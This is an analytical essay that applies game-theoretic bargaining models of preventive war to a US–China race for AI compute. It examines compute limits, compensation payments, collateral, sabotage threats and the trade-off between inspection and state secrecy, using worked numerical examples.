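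These patterns depend much less on who makes the offers. Fearon calls a state dissatisfied if it would rather fight at its present odds than keep its present share for ever. Suppose that both states are dissatisfied at some divisions, that each can choose war in any period, and that territory only moves in one direction. Then, unless the initial division is extreme, every peaceful path under defence dominance leads to a roughly equal division. Under offence dominance, a sufficiently unequal start leads to the elimination or near-elimination of the weaker state. Whether a roughly equal start lasts depends on the negotiating procedure.

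At 0.6 in the defence-dominant example, neither state expects better terms later, so neither loses anything by making the division permanent. Under offence dominance, the state that is gaining ground can always expect better terms later, so it has no reason to sign a final settlement. The model stays peaceful in both cases, but under offence dominance the declining state may agree to one small concession after another until it no longer exists, because no single concession is worth fighting over.

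### Assets that come in lumps

Some assets can't be divided into the small pieces that salami tactics require. For example, nationalist feeling may lead a government to value a province only if it holds all of it.

From here on, payoffs are averages per period, so holding half the land forever is worth 0.5 and a one-off cost of 0.5 counts as 0.05. Let b = 2 and suppose state 1 holds 0.6 of the land, which gives it a 0.7 chance of winning a war. War is worth 0.65 to state 1, so it is dissatisfied. If the land were finely divisible, state 1 would demand about 0.008 more and state 2 would agree. Now suppose the smallest piece that can change hands is 0.1. Conceding it would raise state 1's chance of winning to 0.9 and leave state 2 with a payoff of 0.075, whereas war is worth 0.25 to state 2. State 2 therefore refuses, and state 1 goes to war because it prefers war to its present share.

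Smaller pieces reduce the problem but don't remove it. Fearon shows that however small the smallest piece is, sufficiently patient states will fight over it whenever one of them is dissatisfied. Moderate imbalances of power are therefore the dangerous ones, because neither state is dissatisfied when power is roughly balanced, and there is too little left to gain from a war when the imbalance is extreme. Fearon considered this a better argument for the old diplomatic belief that imbalances cause wars than the usual one, which doesn't explain why the weaker state can't simply make concessions.

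Powell objects that indivisibility isn't a separate cause of war. Two states that can't divide a province could draw lots for it, with the same odds each would have in a war but without the destruction. He compares this to firms that choose binding arbitration to avoid the expense of a trial. But the state that loses the draw can still go to war, so the underlying obstacle is again that neither state can commit itself to the result.

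### A jump in the odds

War can also occur over land that states can divide as finely as they like, if p(x) jumps at some point. Fearon imagines two capitals on either side of a river. Each state is fairly safe while it controls its own bank, but its capital will fall once an enemy has any foothold there. Mountain passes and lines of border forts could have the same effect.

Suppose that state 1 holds half the land and would win a war with probability 0.6, perhaps because it has the better army. Any further gain, however small, would raise its odds to 0.9. Both states have war costs of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. War is worth 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 to state 1, which is more than its present half, so it demands more. State 2 compares two options:

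- Fighting is worth 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35.
- Conceding a sliver gives it about half the prize for one more period, which counts as 0.05 in the average. After that its position is worth 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 a period, or 0.045 after discounting. The total is 0.095.

State 2 fights because state 1 can't commit to a permanent division of 0.6 to 0.4. Both states would have been better off with that division than with war, but with odds of 0.9 state 1 could demand far more.

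The jump in this example is much larger than it needs to be. State 2 would fight if its concession raised state 1's odds from 0.6 to anything above about 0.617. If jumps this small caused wars in practice, control of nearly any river could cause one. Powell therefore examined how far the result depends on Fearon's assumptions. In his version, war destroys a fixed fraction k of everything, and the states are very patient. Any jump can still cause war if the dissatisfied state makes the offers. If its opponent makes them, the jump must be at least k/(1 − k), because the opponent then keeps what peace saves and can concede more. If war would destroy 10% of the prize, the jump must be at least about 0.11. If war would destroy half, the jump must be 1, from no chance of victory to certain victory.

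A jump in power is harmless if neither state is dissatisfied. If state 1's cost of war had been above 1, war would have been worth less to it than the 0.5 it already held, so state 2 would have conceded nothing.

### Slices or a jump from AI

Delaney's September 2025 argument about AI amounts to a prediction that power will shift in a jump. A state that breaks a treaty usually loses trade or military cooperation, which gives its promises some weight. Delaney thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, putting it beyond such pressure. It might outgrow the rest of the world, build new kinds of weapons or disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Whether it kept its earlier promises would then depend on its goodwill. Other countries would much prefer sharing the wealth that superintelligence could create to risking nuclear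 war. But without a believable guarantee, they would have a self-interested reason to attack first.

Delaney sees this as essentially the argument that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Delaney's companion article, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes the attacks they have in mind, which range from hacking a rival's data centres to bombing the facilities that power them.

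In an example in Fearon's terms, two states each have half of the compute and even odds in a war. One more step would make state 1 certain to win. If state 2 allows that step, it keeps its half for one more period and then loses everything, so allowing it is worth 0.05 to state 2. If war destroys a fraction k of the prize, fighting is worth 0.5(1 − k). State 2 should therefore fight unless war would destroy more than nine-tenths of the prize.

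But state 1 isn't dissatisfied here, since it would rather keep its half than fight for the whole. If it knows how state 2 will respond, it stops before the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for a similar balance, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for dominance. So even a jump as large as the one Delaney expects need not cause a war if both states can see the threshold coming. That may be hard because, as Delaney notes, satellite images give a fair idea of a data centre's capacity, but not of the algorithms it runs.

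A jump in power is also doubtful. The world has millions of chips, so they can be divided very finely. A jump would have to come from what the chips produce, or from how those products affect the odds of winning a war. It would most plausibly arise in nuclear deterrence. Finding most of a rival's missile submarines is of little use if the rest can still destroy dozens of cities, so p(x) might stay almost flat as compute grows and then rise steeply when an attacker can find them all. *Demonstrating Restraint* stresses how many demanding technical conditions would have to hold before an attacker could reduce the expected retaliation to a level it could accept. Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), doubts that reaching human-level AI first would bring a "discontinuous leap" in military advantage. Lonergan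 (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, likewise sees a good deal of hype in such forecasts and gives Hendrycks and colleagues as an example.

There are other reasons to think the curve is fairly flat throughout. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports the sceptics' view that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything, and that espionage could make any lead short-lived. If so, a state with a small share of the world's compute would be less outmatched than its share suggests, as it would be if defence had the advantage. Nuclear weapons have a similar effect. Fearon wrote in 1996 that many scholars already believed these weapons had given defence the advantage among the major powers.

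The case for a steep curve is that AI can speed up AI research. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited in the same article on the AI race, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that a small initial lead might compound into a much larger one. Each gain can still be small, so compounding doesn't require a jump in power. It resembles offence dominance, where the states can avoid war but the one that falls behind may end up with almost nothing.

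A steep p(x) curve could still act as a jump if AI improved fast enough. A period in Fearon's model is partly the time a state needs to turn its latest gain into military strength. The declining state gets one chance to respond in each period, and peace depends on its being able to refuse a demand that is too large. If a government had no time to react between a rival's tolerable lead and a decisive one, it would face the whole shift in power as a single demand. The shape of p(x) therefore depends on how quickly governments can notice and respond, as well as on the technology.

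Shared uncertainty also makes the curve smoother, and it does not prevent a bargain in Chadefaux's model. Suppose again that the states are evenly matched and that there is a decisive threshold ahead, but neither state knows where it is. Each extra 0.01 of the world's compute has a 2% chance of crossing it. On average, state 1's odds rise by 0.01 for every 0.01 of compute, just as when p(x) = x. With the costs and discount factor used before, state 2 would accept a step of about 0.005, even though this exposes it to a 1% chance of ruin. The states could cross the threshold in a series of such steps without a war. Here too, agreement is harder if the rising state knows more than its rival.

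Governments may also expect a sudden jump in power when the real shift would be gradual. Fearon credits the political scientist Harrison Wagner with suggesting that leaders don't think in smooth probabilities, and may instead feel that they have a chance with what they hold now but would be crushed if they gave up any more. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller similarly argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. A rival convinced that the next training run will be decisive may attack to prevent it, even if the real gain would have been slight.

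*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2017) found that a slow but persistent shift can also cause a preventive war, sometimes after a delay. Suppose that a rising state's odds of winning climb by 0.1 a period, from 0.2 to 0.9, whatever the two states agree. Each state would lose 0.5 by fighting and has a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole stream of prizes is worth 10. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 = 7.5 to the declining state. Seven periods later, the rising state will be able to insist on at least 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.5, which is worth about 4.1 today. Any lasting peace therefore leaves the declining state at most 5.9, which is less than 7.5, so there will be a war at some point even though no single step is large enough to meet Powell's test.

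In Fearon's model, a rising state can't grow by 0.1 a period, because its rival would fight over an increase that large. Peace holds because the rising state limits its growth to what the rival will tolerate. Compute doesn't currently grow this way. American companies build data centres without asking for China's consent, and China has no agreed way to object.

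## Whether a limit on compute removes the reason to delay

If two governments froze the compute that was about to make one of them stronger, that government would have no reason to delay settling the original dispute. But it would lose by accepting the freeze, so the two governments would then have to bargain over that loss.

### What waiting is worth

The following example is illustrative and doesn't come from a published model. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and neither discounts the future. War is too destructive for either state to start, but each still gets a share of the prize equal to its share of power. The rising state has 0.3 of the power in the first period and expects to have 0.8 in the second.

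A lasting settlement on today's terms would give the rising state 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, while leaving the matter open would give it 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. The state therefore gains 0.5 by waiting, or d × (p2 − p1) if it discounts the future, so it signs nothing permanent.

The declining state could offer a permanent share of 0.55, which would also give the rising state 1.1 in total. But the rising state can't commit to keeping those terms once it has 0.8 of the power, so the declining state would gain nothing by offering the extra 0.25.

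Suppose a compute limit holds the rising state's power at 0.3. Waiting gives it 0.3 + 0.3, the same as settling today, so it no longer gains by delaying. Nobody has to trust a promise about the division either, because a state with 0.3 of the power can't take 0.8 of the prize.

A looser limit would leave some reason to delay. If the rising state could still reach 0.5, waiting would be worth 0.2, even though a rise of that size did not provoke an attack in the earlier example based on Chadefaux's model. Relative power has to stay constant, so both states could add chips as long as they did so at the same rate and neither pulled ahead in algorithms.

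### The price of a limit

The limit lowers the rising state's payoff by 0.5 and raises the declining state's by the same amount, from 0.9 to 1.4. The rising state will want compensation. If racing wastes no resources, the rising state will accept no less than 0.5 and the declining state will offer no more than 0.5, so neither can gain from a deal.

States do spend money on races, and Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition is already leading AI companies to cut corners on safety. Suppose that, as a result, racing lowers each state's expected payoff by 0.1. The rising state then expects 1.0 from a race and the declining state expects 0.8. If they agree to a limit and the declining state pays the rising state t, the rising state gets 0.6 + t and the declining state gets 1.4 − t. Both do better than in a race if t is between 0.4 and 0.6.

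More generally, if racing costs the rising state kR and the declining state kD, the payment must lie between

(p2 − p1) − kR and (p2 − p1) + kD.

The width of this range is kR + kD. The costs of racing make agreement possible here, as the costs of war do in Fearon's bargaining range.

| Power gained by racing | Cost of racing to each state | Least the rising state will accept | Most the declining state will pay |
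|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | nothing | 0.15 |

In the last row, the rising state gains so little power that it would accept a limit without getting anything in return. Fearon's chapter in the same volume implies that the United States and China are somewhere near this row, at least militarily. He compares conflict between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by running a risk of nuclear war, so how much a state cares about the issue matters at least as much as its conventional strength. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can neither safely invade it nor make it give up its weapons. Fearon concludes that even massive economic growth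 from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the rising state would ask for little in return for accepting a limit, but a limit would also be less necessary.

The range also shrinks if a limit deprives both states of useful products. If each lost 0.1, the loss would cancel what they saved by not racing, and no payment could leave both better off. A compute limit therefore produces a gain to share only if the harm from racing exceeds the peaceful benefits the states give up.

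### Putting off the limit itself

A rising state may also delay signing the limit. Suppose its power over three periods would be 0.3, 0.55 and 0.8 without a limit, and that signing freezes its power at the current level. Over the three periods it gets 0.9 if it signs today, 0.3 + 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.4 if it signs in the second period, and 1.65 if it never signs. Unless someone compensates it, it will sign late or not at all.

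Full compensation would solve this. If racing costs nothing, the rising state would sign today for 0.75. But the declining state has only 0.7 of today's prize to offer, so it would have to promise the remaining 0.05 for later. By then the rising state will have given up the growth that gave it bargaining power, so the declining state cannot credibly commit to keeping that promise.

Negotiators could also base the limit on the compute each state held at some earlier date. Neither state would then gain by building quickly before it signed, but this wouldn't give the rising state a reason to agree.

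### Who would pay whom

In these examples, the declining state pays the rising one. For compute, that would mean China paying the United States to stop. Most proposals for payments instead have the United States paying China.

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) suggested that the United States and its allies should regulate their most advanced AI systems, share the benefits widely and keep dangerous systems from countries outside the agreement. Sharing the benefits would compensate members for the burden of the other two commitments. O'Keefe was thinking especially of countries in the Global South and left open whether China could join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise describes sharing AI resources as a way to attract states that aren't at the forefront. It also discusses a proposal by Trager and others to use trade as an incentive by requiring certified states to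 restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers what the American government could obtain by offering money or monitored access to private models.

These payments would suit a race in which the follower is the rising state. If China were catching up, the United States could pay it to stay below a limit. The calculation is the same as before, except that the leader is now the declining state and the one that pays.

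A leader that is pulling further ahead could also offer its rival rewards for tolerating its growth. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists three ways to avert an attack on an AI project: protecting the project, threatening retaliation, and offering rewards, including technology sharing. Such rewards might prevent a war, but the leader would keep growing and would still have a reason to wait, unless the technology it shared let its rival keep pace.

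The follower's position is weaker. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three choices for an adversary that can't win the race: accept American hegemony, reach an agreement, or threaten escalating coercion. To get an agreement, it would need to offer something the leader values, such as concessions on trade or in a territorial dispute. In the first example, the smallest acceptable concession was 0.4, more than half of what the declining state gets in the first period.

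### Payments that add power

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things a country could share: the resources for building AI (such as compute, data and skilled people), access to finished systems, and some of the money those systems earn. Each would affect the balance of power differently.

Suppose the follower is rising and the leader gives it chips in return for its agreement. Each unit transferred also raises the follower's later power by half a unit, so the leader can secure agreement by transferring 0.3, which is worth 0.45 to the follower. But the transfer also raises the follower's later power from 0.3 to 0.45, which undoes some of the limit and again gives the follower 0.15 to gain by waiting. The two sides could avoid this by counting the transferred chips towards the follower's ceiling, but the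 follower would then receive less of what it wanted.

If the limit holds, money adds less power directly because the recipient can't spend it on chips above the limit, though it could still buy missiles. Access to a finished model over the internet also strengthens the recipient. The provider can cut off that access, but it can't take back a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

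The easier it is for the leader to withdraw a benefit, the less the follower can rely on it. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use shared benefits to pressure weaker ones. A follower might therefore insist on owning chips outright, although chips it owns are among the benefits the leader would be most worried about providing.

### What happens after the payment

A single payment in advance gives the recipient no reason to keep the bargain. In the two-period example, suppose the rising state receives 0.5 for accepting the limit. It ends up with 1.1 if it keeps to the limit, but 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 if it takes the money and races anyway. Paying at the end is no better, because the declining state would have no reason to pay once its rival had lost the chance to grow.

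*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), examines this problem. In their model, a leader and a laggard do research that advances at an unpredictable pace. Each discovery brings some benefit, but some also turn out to harm both sides. Whoever first develops transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape economies and the balance of power, gains a large further advantage.

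The leader can't buy the laggard off with a lump sum, because the laggard would take the money and go on racing. Regular payments also fail, because the leader would get further ahead while the laggard stood aside, and would stop paying once the laggard could no longer compete. The laggard expects this, so it never agrees.

Sharing technology can sustain a deal that cash can't. The laggard gives up one line of research and receives some of the leader's other discoveries in return. These keep the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader stops sharing, so the leader keeps sharing. Stafford and Trager find that such a bargain can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. When the rewards for winning are high, though, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. If the gap is too large, the laggard can't force the leader to make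 a deal.

States in this model bargain over the sources of power, though they trade knowledge rather than compute. By the same reasoning, regular cash payments might work if a limit on compute bound both states. The gap could not widen while the limit held, so the state receiving the money could still rejoin the race.

O'Keefe worries about the same ability, because benefit sharing would weaken the agreement if a country could leave and keep the compute and model weights it had received. The two arguments are compatible because they concern different states breaking the agreement. The follower's ability to race again protects the agreement if the leader is likely to stop sharing benefits, but shared chips make cheating easier if the follower is likely to cheat.

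O'Keefe proposes expelling a country that cheats and cutting it off from advanced chips. This depends on the remaining members controlling the supply, and China is trying to build its own chip industry. The penalty also would not restrain the United States, which is one of the countries that control the supply.

The leader could instead hand over something it would lose by breaking its promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could keep many AI chips in a country it has little control over. American companies would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States turned on its adversaries. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely because their owners could still use them, whereas money in escrow (held by a third party) has to be returned eventually, and an aggressive government could wait to get it back before acting.

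This is a way of bargaining over where compute is, not how much of it there is. The leader keeps growing, and its chips serve only as collateral for its good behaviour. They have to be worth more to the leader than it could gain by breaking its word. In the example, a rising state that had promised to take only 0.3 of the second prize could gain 0.5 by taking 0.8, so the collateral would have to be worth at least 0.5. If AI made the second prize ten times as large, the collateral would have to be worth at least 5. *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes adding to the collateral as the American economy grows, or using things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. A government powerful enough to threaten its rivals might also be able to take the chips back by force, but only if it did so before the host could destroy them.

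### How long a limit has to last

A temporary limit reduces the value of waiting but doesn't remove it. Suppose the states have infinitely many periods ahead and a discount factor of 0.9. Without a limit, the rising state's share increases from 0.3 to 0.8 in the next period and stays there. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5. If a limit postpones the change by ten periods, waiting is still worth about 1.6, and if it postpones the change by twenty periods, waiting is worth about 0.5.

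A limit that expires can also leave a danger of war. In the earlier example of Krainin's slow but persistent shift, the rising state's chance of winning a war started at 0.2 and rose by 0.1 each period. Fighting was worth 7.5 to the declining state, more than a lasting peace, which was worth at most 5.9.

If a limit holds the odds at 0.2 for twenty periods and they then rise as before, the declining state can wait at first because its losses are far off. But when only four periods of the limit remain, fighting is still worth 7.5 to it, while a lasting peace is worth at most about 7.3. So there is still a war at some point, and a longer limit only postpones it.

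A permanent limit that only slowed the growth would do more to prevent a war. If the odds climbed by 0.05 a period instead of 0.1, the rising state's future claims would never be worth more than about 2.4 today. The declining state could then get up to 7.6, slightly more than it would get by fighting, but the rising state would still have a reason to delay.

How long a limit must last therefore depends on what will happen when it ends. An expiry date does no harm if the source of the growth has disappeared by then, or if the declining state has caught up. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that rivals who expect to close the gap may need reassurance only until they do. But if the limit expires while one side can still build much faster than the other, the two face the same problem as before.

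Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND volume that the most dangerous period is the one before human-level AI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do. A faster and more open race might shorten that period. Her argument counts against a long limit, which would extend the period unless the agreement also gave each government a better idea of the other's progress.

### What recent models say about racing

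The case for a paid limit depends on how bad a race would be, and most of the recent models concentrate on accidents. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a loss of control over superintelligence would have to be before states preferred a moratorium. Two states each decide whether to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. Each state loses C in a catastrophe. If the winner was racing, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe.

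Racing pays because it improves a state's chances. With the values the paper uses for well-informed enemies, a state that races against an equally capable but paused rival wins about 82% of the time. The formulas in its appendix give two thresholds for evenly matched states when W = 1:

- If its rival pauses, a state prefers to pause when C is at least 1.59, so a catastrophe must be about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good.
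- If its rival races, it prefers to pause only when C is at least 8.86.

Between these values, both states pausing and both states racing are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other. Suppose instead that one state is far enough ahead to win 73% of the time when both make the same choice. The leader would then join a pause at C = 0.39, but the follower only at C = 2.79. The follower is harder to persuade because it has more to gain by racing while the leader pauses.

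Roussel and colleagues do not include payments, but sharing benefits with the loser would act like lowering W. At W = 0.7, an evenly matched state would join its rival's pause if C were at least 0.81, about half the earlier figure. A promise to share benefits would have this effect only if the states believed the winner would keep it.

The model also suggests that the loss from racing could be much larger than the 0.1 used above. Each state expects 0.5 if both pause, but only 0.125 if both race and a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. A loss of 0.375 each would leave plenty of room for a bargain. But that figure assumes the 15% risk of catastrophe, which the paper draws from surveys of experts who disagree widely, and a bargain also depends on governments taking the risk seriously. The paper argues that they increasingly do, citing opinion polls, international summits and President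 Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

States in this model can't bargain over compute, because the gap between them is fixed and each can only race or pause. A mutual pause doesn't determine which state wins, since each has the same chance of winning as when both race. The pause removes the risk of catastrophe, but the shift in power is still to come. The model therefore helps explain why both states might give something up to avoid a race, but not how they could agree on what follows.

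Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also leave compute out of the negotiation. Their model has two countries, exactly one of which will develop human-level AI. Each chooses between normal development and a faster kind that spends less effort on reducing risks. Both tend to accelerate when the benefit of coming first outweighs the harm from the added risk. When the harm is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though they may still race. The model assumes that both countries see the same benefits and dangers, which makes cooperation easier.

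*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a bleaker result in a series of games between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in a single round each country's best policy is to sabotage the other. Repeating the game, adding powerful new weapons and allowing pre-emptive strikes all make competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible once Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the loss of control. The countries choose between cooperation and sabotage, and do not trade compute.

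Root's result on repeated play differs from Stafford and Trager's, in which states can sustain a bargain because they meet again and can punish a broken promise. The difference matters for a compute limit because the limit would work only if both governments expected to gain more from many future rounds than from cheating in the current one.

### Sabotage in place of payment

A declining state could threaten its rival instead of compensating it, as in the sabotage scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. That scheme doesn't require states to negotiate over compute. Each state holds back because it expects that sabotage would make an aggressive project fail.

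In the two-period example, suppose that sabotage has a probability z of keeping the rising state's power at 0.3. Racing is then worth 1.0 − 0.5z to that state, and a limit without payment is worth 0.6. Sabotage that works half the time lowers the value of racing to 0.75, which reduces the smallest payment the state will accept from 0.4 to 0.15. If sabotage works at least 80% of the time, the state will accept the limit without payment.

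*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could do the necessary damage without using nuclear weapons. A government is unlikely to risk a nuclear war over one training run unless it thinks its survival depends on the outcome. Threats of smaller attacks are more credible. Mueller notes that a state might hide its part in a cyberattack or sabotage, which would make it hard for the victim to retaliate. But a small attack may delay a project by only a few weeks, so z could be low.

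A declining state would also have to carry out its threat while sabotage could still make a difference. If it waited until its rival had finished training a powerful model, destroying the data centre might achieve little, since the rival could already have copied the model elsewhere. So the declining state would need to know early where the rival was building and how far the work had got.

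## Hidden building and the limits of inspection

A limit on compute works only if each government can tell what the other is building. Chadefaux's proof assumes that they can. If a state can agree to a ceiling and then secretly exceed it, a bargain over assets has the same weakness as a bargain over outcomes, because the declining state can rely only on its rival's promise.

### Why visible build-ups do not lead to war

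Most models of preventive war treat a shift in power as a by-product of economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts come instead from military investment, which a government can choose not to make. A rival that sees the investment can threaten to attack before it takes effect. Debs and Monteiro conclude that if such investments are perfectly visible, there will be no war.

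A simplified version of their game has four steps:

1. The rising state decides whether to start a weapons programme, which costs it k.
2. If there is a programme, the declining state discovers it with probability s. It never sees a programme that isn't there.
3. The declining state attacks or waits.
4. If it waits, the states divide the next period's prize according to their new odds of winning a war.

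In peacetime each state gets a share of the prize equal to its chance of winning a war, and neither discounts the future. The rising state's chance is 0.3 now and will be 0.8 if it completes the programme. A war would cost each state 0.1, and the programme also costs 0.1.

If the declining state is certain to notice a programme, it will attack, because it would lose 0.5 of tomorrow's prize by waiting and only 0.1 by attacking. The rising state would therefore get 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4 if it built and 0.6 if it didn't, so it doesn't build and there is no war.

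In general, the declining state would attack a visible programme if the shift in power, p2 − p1, exceeded the cost of war, c, so the rising state does not build one. If the shift is smaller than c, the declining state tolerates the programme, so there is peace in both cases. The same rise from 0.3 to 0.8 caused a war in the two-period model because the rising state's odds of winning improved there whatever it did.

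The rising state also gets nothing in return for its restraint here. It holds back because it fears an attack, so the declining state doesn't need to offer it anything to accept a limit. The declining state does have to offer something when war would be so destructive that its threat to attack isn't believable, which is probably the case between the United States and China.

### When a programme can be hidden

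If the declining state might miss the programme, the rising state has a gamble to consider. It gains 0.5 if nobody notices, loses 0.1 in a war if somebody does, and pays 0.1 for the programme in both cases. If its rival attacks only on evidence, the rising state builds nothing as long as

s ≥ (p2 − p1 − k)/(p2 − p1 + c),

which is 0.67 with these numbers. A larger shift requires better detection. If the programme would raise the odds by only 0.2, a detection rate of 0.33 would be enough, and if it would raise them by 0.1 or less, it wouldn't be worth its cost even if it were certain to stay secret.

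Below the threshold, neither state can settle on one policy. If the declining state never attacked without evidence, its rival would build. If it always attacked, its rival would save the money and build nothing, and the attack would be pointless. In equilibrium, each state keeps the other guessing:

| Chance of discovering a programme | Rising state builds | Declining state attacks without evidence | Chance of war against a state that built nothing |
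|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 80% | 64% |
| 40% | 29% | 62% | 43% |
| 60% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| 70% | never | never | none |

These percentages come from a very simple game and aren't forecasts. But they illustrate Debs and Monteiro's main result that a state may attack without conclusive evidence because it knows its rival is tempted to finish a weapon in secret. It can therefore end up attacking a state that never had a weapons programme.

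In the last row, where the chance of discovery is 70%, the rising state doesn't build, so it won't be any stronger tomorrow and has no reason to delay. Inspection can therefore remove the reason to delay even if it is imperfect, as long as the declining state has a believable way to punish what it finds.

### Why states turn inspectors away

But secrecy is a choice, since a state that means to keep an agreement could let its rival send inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom make such agreements. Two states that agreed not to race could reach the same balance of power and save the money they would have spent on arms. In 2016 alone, the world spent about 2.2% of its output, or $2.7 trillion, on its armed forces.

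In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and the other watches it. In each of infinitely many periods, the watching state either makes an offer or takes a costly action that ends the game. The arming state chooses whether to admit inspectors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to pay k for a build-up that succeeds in that period with probability h. The costly action could be an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or a matching build-up, so the model also applies to nuclear powers that would never start a war over the issue. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

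An arms control deal gives the arming state better terms for as long as nobody catches it building. Without inspectors, such a deal is possible if

d × (h + t(1 − h)) × S ≥ d × h × G − k.

Here t is the chance that the watching state notices an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding a conflict or an arms race. G is how much better off the arming state would be with its new weapons than if it were caught and punished. The left side is the reward that cheating puts at risk, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating, less its cost.

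Suppose the prize is worth 1 per period and d is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. Conflict would give the watching state 7 and the arming state 2, and destroy the remaining 1. With its new weapons, the arming state could get 8. S is then 1 and G is 6. Let k be 0.05. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watching state needs at least a 49% chance of noticing it, and if the chance of success is 15%, it needs at least 82%. Fast programmes are harder to limit because there is less time to catch them.

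Inspectors raise t. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned nothing except whether the other side was cheating, the two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would know about a violation at once and could respond, however slowly or weakly, just as it would have without an agreement. So even a very large shift in power caused by AI wouldn't by itself rule out a negotiated limit.

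Inspectors usually do learn other things, such as where a base is vulnerable or how few shells are in store. If the watching state learns too much, it will prefer to attack or to build up its own forces. The deal therefore also requires that the watching state's payoff from exploiting what it learned, plus the arming state's payoff from expelling the inspectors and building, not exceed the total to be divided. In the example, inspections can raise the watching state's conflict payoff from 7 to at most about 7.46.

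Suppose that spies and satellites alone give a 30% chance of detection. If each ten percentage points that inspectors add to that chance shifts 0.1 of the value of conflict from the arming state to the watching state, inspections become good enough when conflict is worth about 7.2 to the watching state, and a deal is possible. If each ten points shifts 0.3, inspections become good enough only when conflict is worth about 7.9 to the watching state. The arming state would never admit inspectors on those terms, and its promise is not credible without them.

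Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Its severity depends partly on the weapon, because one that is small, quick to build and similar to civilian goods takes more searching to find. The severity also depends on which other secrets are kept in the same place. A uranium enrichment plant is large, slow to build and separate from most military activity, whereas the enriched uranium could be turned into a bomb at any of many military bases. A ban on making the material is therefore easier to check than a ban on making the bomb.

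### Iraq, and two contrasting cases

Iraq is the paper's main case. It suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet the United States invaded in 2003, largely to end them. American intelligence had little direct evidence that the programmes continued, but Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear and biological work before, and analysts presumed it was doing so again.

Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The office was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow the regime, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. In recorded meetings, Saddam and senior officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Few people in Washington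 recognised this concern, and most took Iraq's resistance as evidence of hidden weapons.

Debs and Monteiro had argued that inspectors could never prove that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors could have satisfied the United States, and that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, did satisfy it at modest cost. But Iraq, they argue, could not have survived that much inspection. They also claim that without this trade-off between satisfying the United States and surviving, there would have been no war. This last claim is harder to accept, because it assumes that Washington would have left Saddam in power once it was sure about the weapons.

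Britain had a similar reason for rejecting inspection of land and air forces between the world wars. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the Admiralty noted that this was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. If France had seen how little there was, it would have stopped believing in the British guarantee against a German attack. (Large warships were easier to limit because spies and newspapers could count them in the yards.)

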